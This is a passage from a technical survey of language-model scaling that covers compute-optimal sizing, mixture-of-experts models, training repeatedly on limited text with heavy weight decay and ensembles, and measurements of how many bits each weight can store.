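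These calculations describe an idealised model family, because Meta used different text and split it into tokens differently. They also extrapolate far beyond the formula's data, since 15 trillion tokens is 30 times the longest training run used to fit it. The division into a size term and a data term is also an approximation. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a law that couples the two, as Kaplan and colleagues had done. It reports that, on one large set of training runs, this law had about a third of the Chinchilla formula's error in predicting the loss of larger models, although the two laws did about equally badly on the most distant predictions. The rule of 20 tokens per weight has held up better than the formula's constants. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that later studies have reproduced the rule and found it robust to sizeable errors in the inputs.

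### Why the returns might never stop

Size could go on paying if text draws on an enormous number of separate facts and skills, most of which rarely come up. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, analysed a very simple version of this idea. A learner has to give the right label for each word it meets. It memorises the label of every word it has seen and fails only on new ones. If word i comes up with probability θᵢ, the expected error after n examples is

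Σ θᵢ(1 − θᵢ)ⁿ

which is the chance that the next word is one the learner has never met. If there are only m words, all equally common, the error shrinks like e^(−n/m) and there is soon nothing left to learn. Real vocabularies are more lopsided. Suppose the list of words never ends and the i-th most common has a probability proportional to 1/i^(1+α), a pattern known as Zipf's law. The error then falls only as n^(−α/(1+α)). With α = 1 it is about 7% after 100 examples and 0.7% after 10,000, and it never reaches zero because there are always rarer words to come. Hutter conjectured that the slow power laws seen in practice require data of unbounded complexity.

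Hutter's learner has unlimited memory, so the result concerns the amount of data. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, added a limit on capacity. They supposed that text prediction breaks down into separate units of knowledge or skill, that the k-th most useful unit matters with a probability proportional to 1/k^(1+α), and that a model learns the most useful ones first. If every unit takes up C weights, a model with N weights has room for n = N/C of them. The loss from the units it lacks is proportional to

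Σ 1/k^(1+α) over all k above n ≈ n^(−α)/α

so the excess loss falls as N^(−α), the same form as the size term of Hoffmann and colleagues. With their α of 0.34, ten times as many weights would leave 46% of the excess loss, whatever the starting size. The next unit is always worth learning, and always worth less than the last.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task in which this mechanism works. They trained networks on 500 puzzles, some far more common in the training data than others. In each puzzle, the network had to determine whether the number of 1s in three particular positions of a 100-digit binary string was odd or even. A network either solved a given puzzle or failed it, depending on whether its size exceeded a fairly sharp threshold. Larger networks solved more puzzles, roughly from most to least common, and the average loss over all 500 fell as a smooth power law in network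 size.

The evidence from real language models is weaker. In the Pythia family, larger models predicted more of the tokens almost perfectly, as the theory suggests. But the loss on most tokens fell gradually over several model sizes instead of dropping at one, so if separate units exist, most predictions must depend on several of them. The theory also implies that the data exponent β should equal α/(1 + α), where α is the model-size exponent. The published α of 0.34 gives 0.25, close to the published β of 0.28. The refitted α gives 0.26, but the refitted β is 0.37, with a standard error of 0.02, so the refitted values don't match the theory.

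A power law can also arise without a long tail. A model that approximates a smooth function can use extra weights to approximate it more finely, and its error also falls as a power of the number of weights. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) treats this account and those of Hutter and of Michaud and colleagues as limiting cases of one theory, and suggests that networks learn many units gradually and in parallel. Superposition, the packing of many features into fewer dimensions, is another possible explanation. These explanations are all compatible with the first premise, but none proves it for real text, whose tail might be finite.

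### How developers choose sizes in 2026

The rule of 20 tokens per weight does not account for the computation needed to run a model once it has users. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that a model needs about six operations per weight for each token it trains on and two for each token it processes afterwards. Llama 3 8B therefore took about 7 × 10²³ operations to train. The compute-optimal model for that many operations would have nearly 80 billion weights. The refitted formula predicts that its loss would be 0.05 nats lower, so it would give the right token about 5% more probability. It would also need nearly ten times as many operations to process each token. After about 5 trillion tokens of use, these extra operations would outnumber all those used in training.

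*Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) describes how demand for AI services after ChatGPT's release made this calculation decisive. Meta's largest Llama 2 model and its Llama 3 successor both had 70 billion weights, and Meta spent the extra training budget on more text. Models that reason at length before answering strengthened the incentive to keep models small, because they produce many tokens that the user never reads.

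Developers have since found a way to add weights without a matching rise in computation per token. Most of the largest open models are now mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for any one token. *K2-Horizon* (2026), *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) report the numbers of total weights, active weights and pre-training tokens. The K2-Horizon weight counts exclude the vocabulary tables.

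| Model | Total weights | Active weights | Training tokens | Tokens per total weight | Tokens per active weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon 7B | 6.9 billion | all | 22 trillion | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| K2-Horizon 32B | 32 billion | all | 22 trillion | 680 | 680 |
| K2-Horizon 36B-A4B | 36 billion | 4.7 billion | 22 trillion | 610 | 4,700 |
| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B | 376 billion | 24 billion | 15 trillion | 40 | 640 |
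| Arcee Trinity Large | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 43 | 1,300 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 110 | 2,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 21 | 670 |

Every model in the table was trained on far more than 20 tokens per active weight, and active weights are the ones that determine training compute. Under the 20-token rule, the compute used to train the 32-billion-weight K2-Horizon would have suited an ordinary model of about 190 billion weights. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on about 20 tokens per total weight, but that is a coincidence. Hoffmann and colleagues derived the rule from models in which every weight is active, and it doesn't apply to total weights when only some are active.

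Total size is growing again, and faster than active size. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a model with 744 billion weights, up from 355 billion in its predecessor, while the active weights rose only from 32 to 40 billion. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*, reports that Chinese developers are generally moving to models with more than a trillion weights. The largest open model of the summer was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights according to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026). Some developers say they build large models because capacity is scarce. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 519 billion weights, a size chosen "to maximize knowledge capacity" within the limits of the developers' hardware and an acceptable response time.

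The two DeepSeek-V4 models suggest that extra weights help more with recalling facts than with reasoning. V4-Pro has 5.6 times as many weights as V4-Flash and nearly four times as many active ones, but was trained on almost the same amount of text. Before any fine-tuning, V4-Pro correctly answered 55% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA Verified, against 30% for V4-Flash. On FACTS Parametric, another test of knowledge, the scores were 63% and 34%. The gap was much smaller on MATH, a set of competition problems, at 65% and 57%, and it almost vanished on a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. We would expect this pattern if small models learn common skills but run out of room for rare facts. It also supports the first premise, because V4-Flash had evidently not learned everything that can be learned from 32 trillion tokens.

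### Whether existing weights are all in use

These results do not establish the third step of the capacity argument, because a falling loss curve shows that extra weights help but not how many of the existing ones are in use. If every language model wasted exactly half of its weights, only N/2 would be useful, and the size term would be A′/(N/2)^α for some constant A′. With A′ set to 321, this is the same curve as 406.4/N^0.34, so Hoffmann and colleagues would have measured the same losses and published the same constants. If the wasted share grew with model size, it could similarly affect the exponent without being detectable from the curve.

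Extra weights can also help a network train even if the trained network doesn't use them. Lawrence, Giles and Tsoi concluded that the surplus units in their student networks had made training easier. Some of the gain from size in language models could also come from easier training, but we couldn't tell from the loss alone.

The third step relies on gradient descent, which adjusts any weight whose small change would lower the loss. If text has a long tail, there is always more for a spare weight to encode. This creates pressure to use every weight, but only through small changes. In many networks, a neuron that never switches on during training passes no signal back to its weights, so they don't change even if the model could gain from them. The designers of mixture-of-experts models don't rely on this pressure either. Without correction, these models tend to send most tokens to a few experts,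 so both DeepSeek and Arcee added mechanisms to even out the load, partly because idle experts waste hardware. The pressure also weakens as models grow. By the published formula, doubling an 8-billion-weight model lowers the loss by 0.037 nats, compared with 0.007 for an ordinary model of a trillion weights.

Comparisons between generations of models suggest that older ones did not make the best use of their weights. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has fewer than half as many weights as its predecessor V3.2, which had 671 billion, yet it did better on most of DeepSeek's tests, including both tests of factual knowledge. It did worse on some, including a programming test on which it scored 57% against V3.2's 64%. *DeepSeek-V4* credits improvements in design, data and training. Later in the year, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reported that a model with 8 or 16 billion active weights performed about as well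 as V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active weights, and attributed the gain partly to better-chosen text. Better data makes these results harder to interpret, because a model trained on more relevant text may store more useful information without storing more information overall. Even so, the results suggest that V3.2 could have made better use of its weights.

A model can also use a weight without needing it for every token. *K2-Horizon* compares two models trained on the same 22 trillion tokens: a dense model with 32 billion weights, all of them active, and a sparse model with 36 billion, of which fewer than 5 billion are active at a time. The sparse model matched the dense one or came within a few points of it on every benchmark. It also had an improved attention mechanism, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity. But it suggests that a dense model does far more computation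 on each token than that token requires, even if almost all of its weights matter for some token.

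## Training large models repeatedly on a fixed amount of text

Language models are still trained on far more tokens than they have weights. In a count of 257 models, *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) reports a median of 1,040 tokens per weight for ordinary models with 1 to 10 billion weights, and 210 for those with 10 to 100 billion. But web text grows by only about 3% a year, while the computation used for pre-training quadruples, according to estimates cited in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025).

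Suppose a developer starts from Llama 3 8B, increases the training text by 3% a year, and uses all the remaining computation to train a larger model. The number of tokens per weight falls from 1,900 to about 2.5 after five years, and in the sixth year weights outnumber tokens. The developer could instead use the computation to train on the same text several times, where each complete pass is called an epoch. Either way, a powerful model gets many chances to fit the accidents of a fixed sample, which is what worried classical statisticians.

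### What a repeated token is worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion weights and found that the first few repeats cost almost nothing. A model with 8.7 billion weights that read 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion different tokens once. They described the declining value of repeats by replacing the number of tokens in the standard loss formula with an effective number,

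D′ = U + 15U(1 − e^(−(R − 1)/15))

where U is the number of different tokens and R is the number of epochs. Four epochs are worth 3.7 epochs of new text, and 16 are worth about 10.5. No number of epochs is worth more than 16.

In another experiment, Muennighoff and colleagues trained models on only 100 million tokens. By the standard formula, the compute-optimal model for a single pass over this text has about 7 million weights. The lowest loss came from models 20 to 60 times larger, trained for 20 to 60 epochs. Most models in that size range have more weights than the text has tokens. With still more weights or epochs, the loss rose again. Muennighoff and colleagues left this rise out of their own formula because they expected that suitable regularisation could prevent it.

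### Heavy weight decay

Kim and colleagues tested that expectation with 200 million tokens of web text and no fixed limit on computation. With the usual weight decay setting of 0.1, a model with 300 million weights improved for a while and then got worse. Even with the best number of epochs for each size, a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss with this recipe was about 3.75 nats.

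The largest model had room to store the whole text. Its 1.4 billion weights can hold about 5 billion bits, at the 3.5 to 4 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues estimated. The text contains only about 1 billion bits, at a loss of 3.4 nats, or about 5 bits, per token.

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. In the training method used here, the fraction removed is the learning rate multiplied by the decay setting. At a learning rate of 0.001, a weight that the data does not reinforce halves in about 6,900 steps with a decay setting of 0.1, and in about 220 steps with a setting of 3.2. Training reinforces a pattern found throughout the text at nearly every step, but it reinforces a detail peculiar to one passage only when the model reads that passage again. Strong decay therefore removes much of what the model learned about that detail between readings.

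When Kim and colleagues tuned the decay for each size, the best settings were 0.8 for 150 million weights, 1.6 for 300 million, and 3.2 for both 600 million and 1.4 billion. The last is about 30 times the usual value. The loss then fell at every increase in size, roughly following

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

with N in billions of weights. This agrees with theory for linear regression, in which the right amount of regularisation removes the peak of double descent.

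The best single model beat all the smaller ones even though it had seven weights for every token, which makes it heavily over-parameterised by the example count. In the formula, doubling the size halves the loss's excess over 3.43. At 1.4 billion weights that excess is only about 0.04 nats, so by this formula a larger model could improve by at most that much. Even with weight decay heavy enough to keep extra weights from doing harm, the shortage of text soon limits how much they help.

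### Adding overfitting to the loss formula

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured the damage from repetition separately from its benefits. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion weights on 50 million to 6 billion different tokens, for up to 16 epochs. They fitted the standard formula to the single-epoch runs, used it to predict the others as if every repeated token were new, and added a fourth term for the difference:

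L = E + A/N^α + B/(UR)^β + P(R − 1)^δ (N/U^γ)^κ

The first three terms are the standard ones. Repeated tokens count in full in the third, because the model still learns something from rereading them. The fourth term is the penalty for overfitting, which is zero for a single epoch, grows with the number of repeats and the size of the model, and shrinks as the amount of unique text grows. P sets the size of the penalty, and the exponents set how fast it changes. In the simplest version the penalty is P(R − 1)N/U, so doubling the model doubles it and going from two epochs to four triples it. The full version fits better with δ and κ above 1, so each further epoch adds a larger penalty than the one before.

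A larger model can be the better choice even when the penalty for repetition grows with model size, because a small model needs more epochs to use up the same computation. For 500 million tokens and a budget of 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, the standard formula gives 700 million weights and 10 epochs, while the new law gives 2.2 billion weights and three epochs. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models, and the larger one reached a lower perplexity, 17.7 against 20.4, although it had more than four weights per token. Muennighoff and colleagues had recommended putting more of the extra computation into epochs. Lovelace and colleagues traced that advice to constants borrowed from Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments, and found that the disagreement disappeared when they refitted the constants to the 2023 runs.

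Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the coefficient P by about 70%. With 250 million tokens and the usual decay, doubling the compute budget to 10¹⁹ operations made the recommended model slightly worse, raising its perplexity from 22.9 to 23.1. With strong decay, the same doubling lowered perplexity from 21.7 to 20.3. But strong decay raised the loss of models trained for a single epoch, so it is a poor choice when text is plentiful.

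Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, propose a law that also keeps the loss below that of a model that has learned nothing, L₀:

L = E + (L₀ − E) · h/(1 + h), with h = a/N^α + b/T^β + cN^γ/U^δ

The three parts of h stand for too few weights, too little training (T counts tokens with repeats) and overfitting. The number of epochs does not appear in the overfitting part because L is the lowest loss reached at any point in training, as if someone had stopped at the best moment. If training lasts long enough for the middle part to vanish, the first part falls as the model grows and the last part rises. This is the U-shaped curve of classical statistics, with its lowest point at

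N* = (αaU^δ / γc)^(1/(α + γ))

Even a U-shaped curve may not reach its lowest point at the model size classical advice recommends. In an experiment with 60,000 images of handwritten digits, the best size was around 250,000 weights, or about four per image. Bryant and Liu also stress that the fitted constants hold for only one training recipe, including its regularisation. When Kim and colleagues changed the weight decay as their models grew, the curve no longer rose over the range they tested.

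The best model size for a given amount of text therefore varies a good deal between studies. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, used one training recipe throughout and estimated that 500 million tokens of web text, read about five times, could support a model of only 164 million weights. That is less than a tenth of the size that worked well for Lovelace and colleagues with the same number of tokens.

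There is more agreement that larger models tolerate fewer repeats of the same text. With 1 billion tokens, Chai and Xiong found that the best number of passes through the text fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million weights to about 4 for one with 2 billion. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, mixed 100 million tokens of specialist text with ordinary web text. On mathematical and scientific text, a model with 520 million weights did about 0.5 nats better with 8 passes, and so half the training, than with 16. Copying the best number of passes from a model with 80 million weights would have worsened results by 0.85 nats on medical text and 2.5 nats on court cases.

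Tuning weight decay reduces the harm from increasing model size without making additional text less valuable. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tuned it for each model, then compared training on 100 million and 400 million tokens. The gap in loss widened as the models grew, whereas the standard formula implies that it should be the same at every size. Hiding random parts of the input during training lowered the loss further, by 0.006 nats for a model with 72 million weights and 0.03 nats for one with 1.4 billion.

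### Averaging several models

Kim and colleagues got a larger improvement by training several models on the same text, each with a different random start and a different text order, and averaging their predictions. An average of three models with 300 million weights each beat 3.43 nats, the estimated limit for a single model of unlimited size. For an unlimited number of 300-million-weight models, the estimate was 3.34, or 3.27 if each one trained for longer with less weight decay. For an unlimited number of models of unlimited size, it was 3.17, though this figure is an extrapolation from other extrapolations. The usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match it. To match the best ensemble they actually trained, five models with 1.4 billion weights each, the usual recipe would need 3.75 times as much text.

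Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, explain why averaging helps in a simplified model whose first layer is random and fixed. For an ensemble of M models,

expected squared error = S + (V − S)/M

where V is the error of a single model and S is the error that any two models have in common, measured by the average product of their errors. If V is 10 and S is 4, four models together have an error of 4 + 6/4 = 5.5. When the number of weights equals the number of examples, V keeps growing late in training while S stays bounded. Averaging therefore removes the part of the error that grows, and the ensemble can benefit from longer training than any of its members.

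The formula resembles Geman and colleagues' split of error into bias and variance, but their variance came from drawing different training samples. Here all the models are trained on the same text, so averaging cannot remove the mistakes that the text causes in all of them. The theory assumes squared error and random features, a setting very different from a transformer, though Yang and colleagues saw the same behaviour in small language models. Four models trained on 100 million tokens together reached a loss 0.16 nats lower than one model twice as wide that used the same total computation.

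In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) found a way to build an ensemble with less computation. They trained a model with 1.8 billion weights on 100 million tokens, repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate, and saved a copy of the model each time the rate reached its lowest point. Each new copy also learned from the predictions of the previous one. Their best ensemble matched what a standard recipe would do with about 12.9 times as much text. An ordinary ensemble of eight models already matched what the same recipe would do with about 10 times as much. This baseline is weaker than the one Kim and colleagues used, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

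The extra weights matter mostly during training. Kim and colleagues generated text with an ensemble of eight models, then trained a single student with 300 million weights on a mixture of this and the original text. The student's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best ordinarily trained model of that size. They also used one such model to train a new one of the same size, which reached a loss of about 3.43 without a larger network. A model of 300 million weights could evidently represent a much better predictor than ordinary training found.

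The classical warning is therefore right about models trained with the usual settings. They overfit when they have too many weights for their text, and fitting the noise hurts their predictions, although it can be harmless in linear regression. But in these experiments, larger models with heavy weight decay did better than the smaller models that the classical view recommends, as did averages of several models.

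### The comparison with the brain

Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* that present networks are ten million times too small. A person has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and learns from about 200 million tokens of language. Counting each synapse as a weight gives 500,000 weights per token, whereas the compute-optimal rule for language models gives one weight per 20 tokens. People learn from far less text than a model trained on 30 trillion tokens, and Vegesna and colleagues argue that having many more weights may be part of the reason.

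A synapse, like a weight, sets how strongly one unit affects another, but a network can use the same weight in many places, while a synapse sits in only one. AlexNet's first layer applies about 35,000 weights at 3,025 positions in the image, making 105 million connections. A brain would need a separate synapse for each. The number of synapses is therefore closer to a count of connections than of independently adjustable numbers. Many synapses also serve sight, movement and other functions that a language model doesn't have.

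Those other functions have their own training data. A 20-year-old has been awake for roughly 420 million seconds, so 200 million tokens is about one every two seconds. The senses supply information all that time, and even 1,000 useful bits a second would add up to several hundred times as much information as the language. This can't be the whole explanation, though, since people who are blind from birth also learn to speak and reason from a modest amount of language.

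Evolution may count as training too. It cannot have set each synapse individually, because the human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 6 billion bits, far less than one bit per synapse. But the genome could specify a good wiring plan and good rules for learning. At 3.6 bits per token, the 200 million tokens of language a person hears contain only about 0.7 billion bits, so even a modest part of the genome could hold as much information. Engineers have given language models some of the same help by choosing their design and training methods.

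Kim and colleagues trained their models on 200 million tokens, the same amount of text that a person hears in this comparison. Their fitted laws give a loss of 3.17 nats for that amount of text, even with unlimited weights and unlimited models to average. With unlimited text, the same laws give a loss between 1.89 and 1.96 nats. Unlimited size lowered the loss about as much as five times more text would, but a model trained on 30 trillion tokens has read 150,000 times as much as a person hears. If the brain's advantage is its size, that advantage must depend on a way of learning that these experiments did not use.

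Vegesna and colleagues also rely on a scaling law from a paper by Baron and colleagues (October 2026). It takes the four terms of Lovelace and colleagues and subtracts a fifth for the benefit of averaging M models:

F/(N^ν U^ε R^ρ) · (1 − 1/M)^μ

This is zero for a single model and approaches a ceiling as M grows. The constant F and the other exponents determine how the ceiling depends on the size of each model, the amount of text and the number of epochs. The paper also gives a rule for raising weight decay with model size and the number of epochs. At 16 times the computation used to fit the rule, its loss stayed within 0.01 nats of the loss from the best settings.

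The headline figure is a much longer extrapolation. For 5 trillion tokens and 10²⁹ operations, the law gives an optimal size of nearly 2 quadrillion weights across the whole ensemble, about 7,000 times the usual compute-optimal number. Training Llama 3 8B took about 1/140,000 of that compute. Some of the runs behind the weight decay rule used 50 million tokens, a hundred-thousandth of the 5 trillion assumed here. Lovelace and colleagues, whose formula supplies the overfitting term, say they cannot confirm that their exponents hold at the scale of leading models. Small experiments give good support for the direction of the advice, but a slight error in any exponent could change the recommended size enormously.

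In a related proposal, *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (Gwern, 2024) suggests training extremely over-parameterised models on small, varied and carefully filtered datasets, with very high learning rates. The models would perform badly and memorise little for most of training, then suddenly reach a solution that generalises much as people do. The idea draws on double descent and on "grokking", in which some small networks start to generalise long after they have fitted their training data. Gwern labels the proposal speculative and rates it "unlikely" to be right overall.

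Mandal and colleagues combined some of these ingredients, using 18 weights per token, heavy regularisation and a learning rate that rose and fell. Training for 960 epochs instead of 256 lowered the ensemble's loss by only 0.016 nats, so there was no sign of a sudden jump. But Gwern has in mind models with trillions of weights, about a thousand times larger than theirs, and suggests judging them on arithmetic and on images altered to fool a classifier. Improvement on these tests might not show up in average loss on web text.

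## Measuring storage capacity in bits per parameter

Loss curves show whether a larger model would predict better, but not how much a given model has stored. Researchers can measure storage more directly by training a network on data whose information content they know, then using the network to compress the same data. Any saving must come from information stored in the weights. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the main published estimates at 2 to 4 bits per weight.

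### Counting the bits a network saves

Arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compressor. The number of bits it uses for each token equals the model's loss on that token, so well-predicted tokens take almost no bits.

Morris and colleagues applied this to small GPT-style models trained on sequences of 64 tokens, with each token chosen at random from 2,048 possibilities. Encoding a sequence without the model takes 11 bits per token, or 704 bits in all. If the trained model gives every correct token a probability of 1/4, encoding the sequence with the model takes 2 bits per token, or 128 in all, so the model must hold 576 bits of information about that sequence. General knowledge cannot explain the saving, because random tokens follow no pattern. The sequences are also independent of one another, so their savings can be added up.

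To find a model's capacity, researchers trained it on larger and larger datasets until the total amount of information it stored stopped rising. Models with between 100,000 and 20 million weights levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight, though individual results ranged from 2.9 to 4.2. Training with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits stored nothing about the data. These figures are lower bounds, since a better training method might fit more into the same weights.

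### Facts about invented people

Random tokens are an odd thing to memorise. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used something closer to ordinary knowledge, short English biographies of people who don't exist. Each one gives a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work, and uses one of two pronouns. The place of work follows from the employer, so it adds no information. With 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects and 263 employers, one person's details contain

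log₂(2 × 67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263) ≈ 47.6 bits

and the name adds some more. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the loss on the words that convey these facts, since predicting the words "was born on" is not knowledge of anyone. They also proved a lower limit on the number of bits a network needs to reach a given loss. The limit is an average over random sets of facts, because a designer could build any one particular set into the network's structure and need no weights at all.

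"Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3, Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws" describes networks of 1 million to 500 million weights trained on up to 10 million biographies. When each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, the best networks stored slightly more than 2 bits per weight, and none stored more than 2.3. Networks recalled nearly all the facts if they had at least one weight for every 1.8 bits of information. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the best networks stored about 1 bit per weight.

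Networks that saw each biography in a different wording every time stored slightly more than networks that saw it in one fixed wording, probably because those that saw one wording wasted some capacity on memorising the sentences. After some fine-tuning, the networks could also answer direct questions about the stored facts.

The network's design made surprisingly little difference to its capacity. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, networks still stored about 2 bits per weight after Allen-Zhu and Li removed all the feed-forward layers, where researchers often suppose transformers store facts. A mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts stored only 1.3 times less per weight than an ordinary model, though it used just 8.8% of its weights for any one token.

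Several things could explain why this figure is lower than the one from random tokens. The biography networks also had to learn English sentences, which the count leaves out. They trained for less time too, whereas the settings that Morris and colleagues report imply that one of their larger models would have trained more than 50,000 times on a dataset just large enough to fill it. How accurately the network must recall the data also matters, because a network usually stores the most bits when it has too much to learn and remembers much of it imperfectly.

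### Does capacity grow faster than the number of weights?

These studies treat capacity as proportional to size. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, challenged this in October. Their networks learned facts such as "Paris, capital of, France", in which the first two tokens determine the third. Every entity had its own token, and the facts were random. For each number of facts, N, they searched for the narrowest one-layer network that could recall all of them. (A network's width is how many numbers it uses to represent each token.) The best fit was

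width = 2.76 ln(N + 80.6) − 10.1

where ln is the natural logarithm. As the number of facts rose from 45 to 49,920, the width rose only from about 3 to 19. Basareh and colleagues count the embedding table, which holds a row of numbers for every token, separately from the other weights. Morris and colleagues and Allen-Zhu and Li include it in their totals. Without the table, the largest network had 4,617 weights, or fewer than one for every ten facts.

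Basareh and colleagues attribute earlier reports of linear growth to short training and weak tuning, and their experiments support part of this explanation. They showed the networks each fact up to 40,000 times and tuned several training settings together. When they tuned only the learning rate and the batch size, as some earlier studies had, the required width grew roughly as N^0.75, and the weights outside the table grew faster than the number of facts.

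The model's 4,617 weights outside the embedding table cannot hold 49,920 random facts. In the largest dataset, each fact is a choice among 16,640 entities, which takes about 14 bits to specify, so the facts together contain about 700,000 bits. Storing them in those weights would take 152 bits per weight, but a weight has at most 32. Nearly all the information must be in the embedding table, which has a row of 19 numbers for each entity.

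| Facts | Width | Weights outside the table | Weights in the table | Bits in the facts | Bits per weight, without the table | Bits per weight, with the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 3.3 | 180 | 60 | 176 | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| 1,560 | 10.3 | 1,400 | 5,400 | 14,000 | 9.8 | 2.06 |
| 12,480 | 16 | 3,300 | 67,000 | 150,000 | 45 | 2.15 |
| 49,920 | 19 | 4,600 | 316,000 | 700,000 | 152 | 2.18 |

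When Basareh and colleagues also include the table, they find 2.04 to 2.19 bits per weight across their six largest datasets, and their statistical tests favour curves that level off. Capacity is then again roughly proportional to the number of weights. Their bits-per-weight figure is also close to what Allen-Zhu and Li found with a fortieth as many exposures to each fact. Poor training can keep a network below its limit, but much longer training and better tuning did not change the limit much.

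A constant number of bits per weight also explains the logarithm. Each entity is the subject of three facts, so its row has to supply about 42 bits, which takes 19 numbers at 2.2 bits each. With ten times as many entities, there would be ten times as many rows, but each fact would contain only 3.3 more bits, so each row would need just four or five more numbers.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) prove in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* that a one-layer transformer can work this way. The row for each subject combines all the answers about it, and the rest of the network only selects the requested one. In their experiments, training found solutions of this type. When they froze the selecting part and supplied suitable rows for a new set of facts, it retrieved those facts without retraining. They note that this design uses about as many parameters in total as designs that store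 facts in the other weights.

A language model has a fixed vocabulary and spells most names with several tokens, so it cannot add a row for every new person or place. In another experiment, closer to this situation, Basareh and colleagues kept the number of facts at 9,216 but went from 9,216 entities with one relation to 96 entities with 96 relations, which cut the table from 9,217 rows to 192. The required width rose from 6 to 45, and the weights outside the table rose from about 500 to 25,000. Counting all the weights, the first network stores 2.2 bits per weight and the second 1.8, so when the table was too small for the facts, other weights stored them about as efficiently.

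Varying the depth gives much the same result. At a fixed width of 8, a network with 16 layers could recall 4,850 facts, less than seven times the 730 that a one-layer network could. But the larger dataset has more entities, so each fact contains more bits, and the table makes up much of both networks. When all the bits and weights are counted, the networks stored between 1.9 and 2.4 bits per weight at every depth tested.

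The logarithmic formula for width is less certain than its close fit suggests. Up to 6,240 facts, a power law also fitted acceptably, so the case for the logarithm depends on the three largest datasets. The biggest of these networks had only about 320,000 weights, and every fact was a single-token answer to a two-token prompt.

### Memorising with the square root of N

Basareh and colleagues also contrast linear growth with a much more favourable theoretical result. In *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, Kajitsuka and Sato (2024) prove that a transformer can memorise one label for each of N sequences with roughly √N weights if the tokens are distinct enough. They also prove that it needs at least about that many. If we ignore constants and logarithms, a million yes-or-no labels would take about 1,000 weights.

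But each weight then needs about 1,000 binary digits. The construction packs many labels into the digits of a single very long number, and a narrow network with roughly √N layers extracts them. The weights still contain about a million bits in total, as they must, because there are 2^1,000,000 ways to assign a million yes-or-no labels. Kajitsuka and Sato also show that if each weight is limited to about N^ε digits, for some ε between 0 and ½, the construction needs about N^(1−ε) weights. With a fixed number of digits, ε is zero and the number of weights again grows linearly with N.

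Their version with an embedding table adds a term proportional to the vocabulary. In Basareh and colleagues' main experiment, the vocabulary grows in proportion to the number of facts, so this term is also linear. Ordinary training also packs labels into digits far less tightly than this. When Morris and colleagues doubled the precision of the weights, capacity rose by only 9%.

### Adapters store different amounts per weight

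The number of weights still gives only a rough estimate of capacity. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, July 2026) used the random-token method to measure LoRA adapters, the small sets of extra weights that developers train on top of a frozen model. On a model with 2.2 million weights, adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable weight. Training the whole model gave 3.95 bits per weight, close to the 3.83 that Morris and colleagues found at the same precision.

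An adapter of about 37,000 weights in the attention layers stored 2.03 bits per weight, while one of nearly the same size in the feed-forward layers stored 3.06. On a larger model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the gap was more than fourfold. This seems to conflict with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that networks without feed-forward layers store just as much. But they trained all the weights together for a long time, whereas an adapter has to work through layers that stay fixed.

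A low measurement can also come from a bottleneck elsewhere in the network. When Tan and colleagues put an adapter on a frozen network with random weights, the adapter stored only 0.71 bits per weight. The frozen output layer could not give any token a probability above about 2%, however much the adapter had learned. Adding one trainable number to scale the outputs raised the figure to 3.23, slightly more than the same adapter stored on a properly trained model. Shorter training also lowered the measurements. They were 14% to 34% lower after 16,000 steps than after 256,000, when they were still rising slowly.

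### Separating memorisation from general knowledge

On real text, a model can save bits without having memorised anything. It may predict the end of a sentence because it has seen that sentence before, or because it knows English. Morris and colleagues separate the two with a reference model that stands in for general knowledge of the language. They define the unintended memorisation of a passage as

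(bits needed with the reference model) − (bits needed with the better of the two models)

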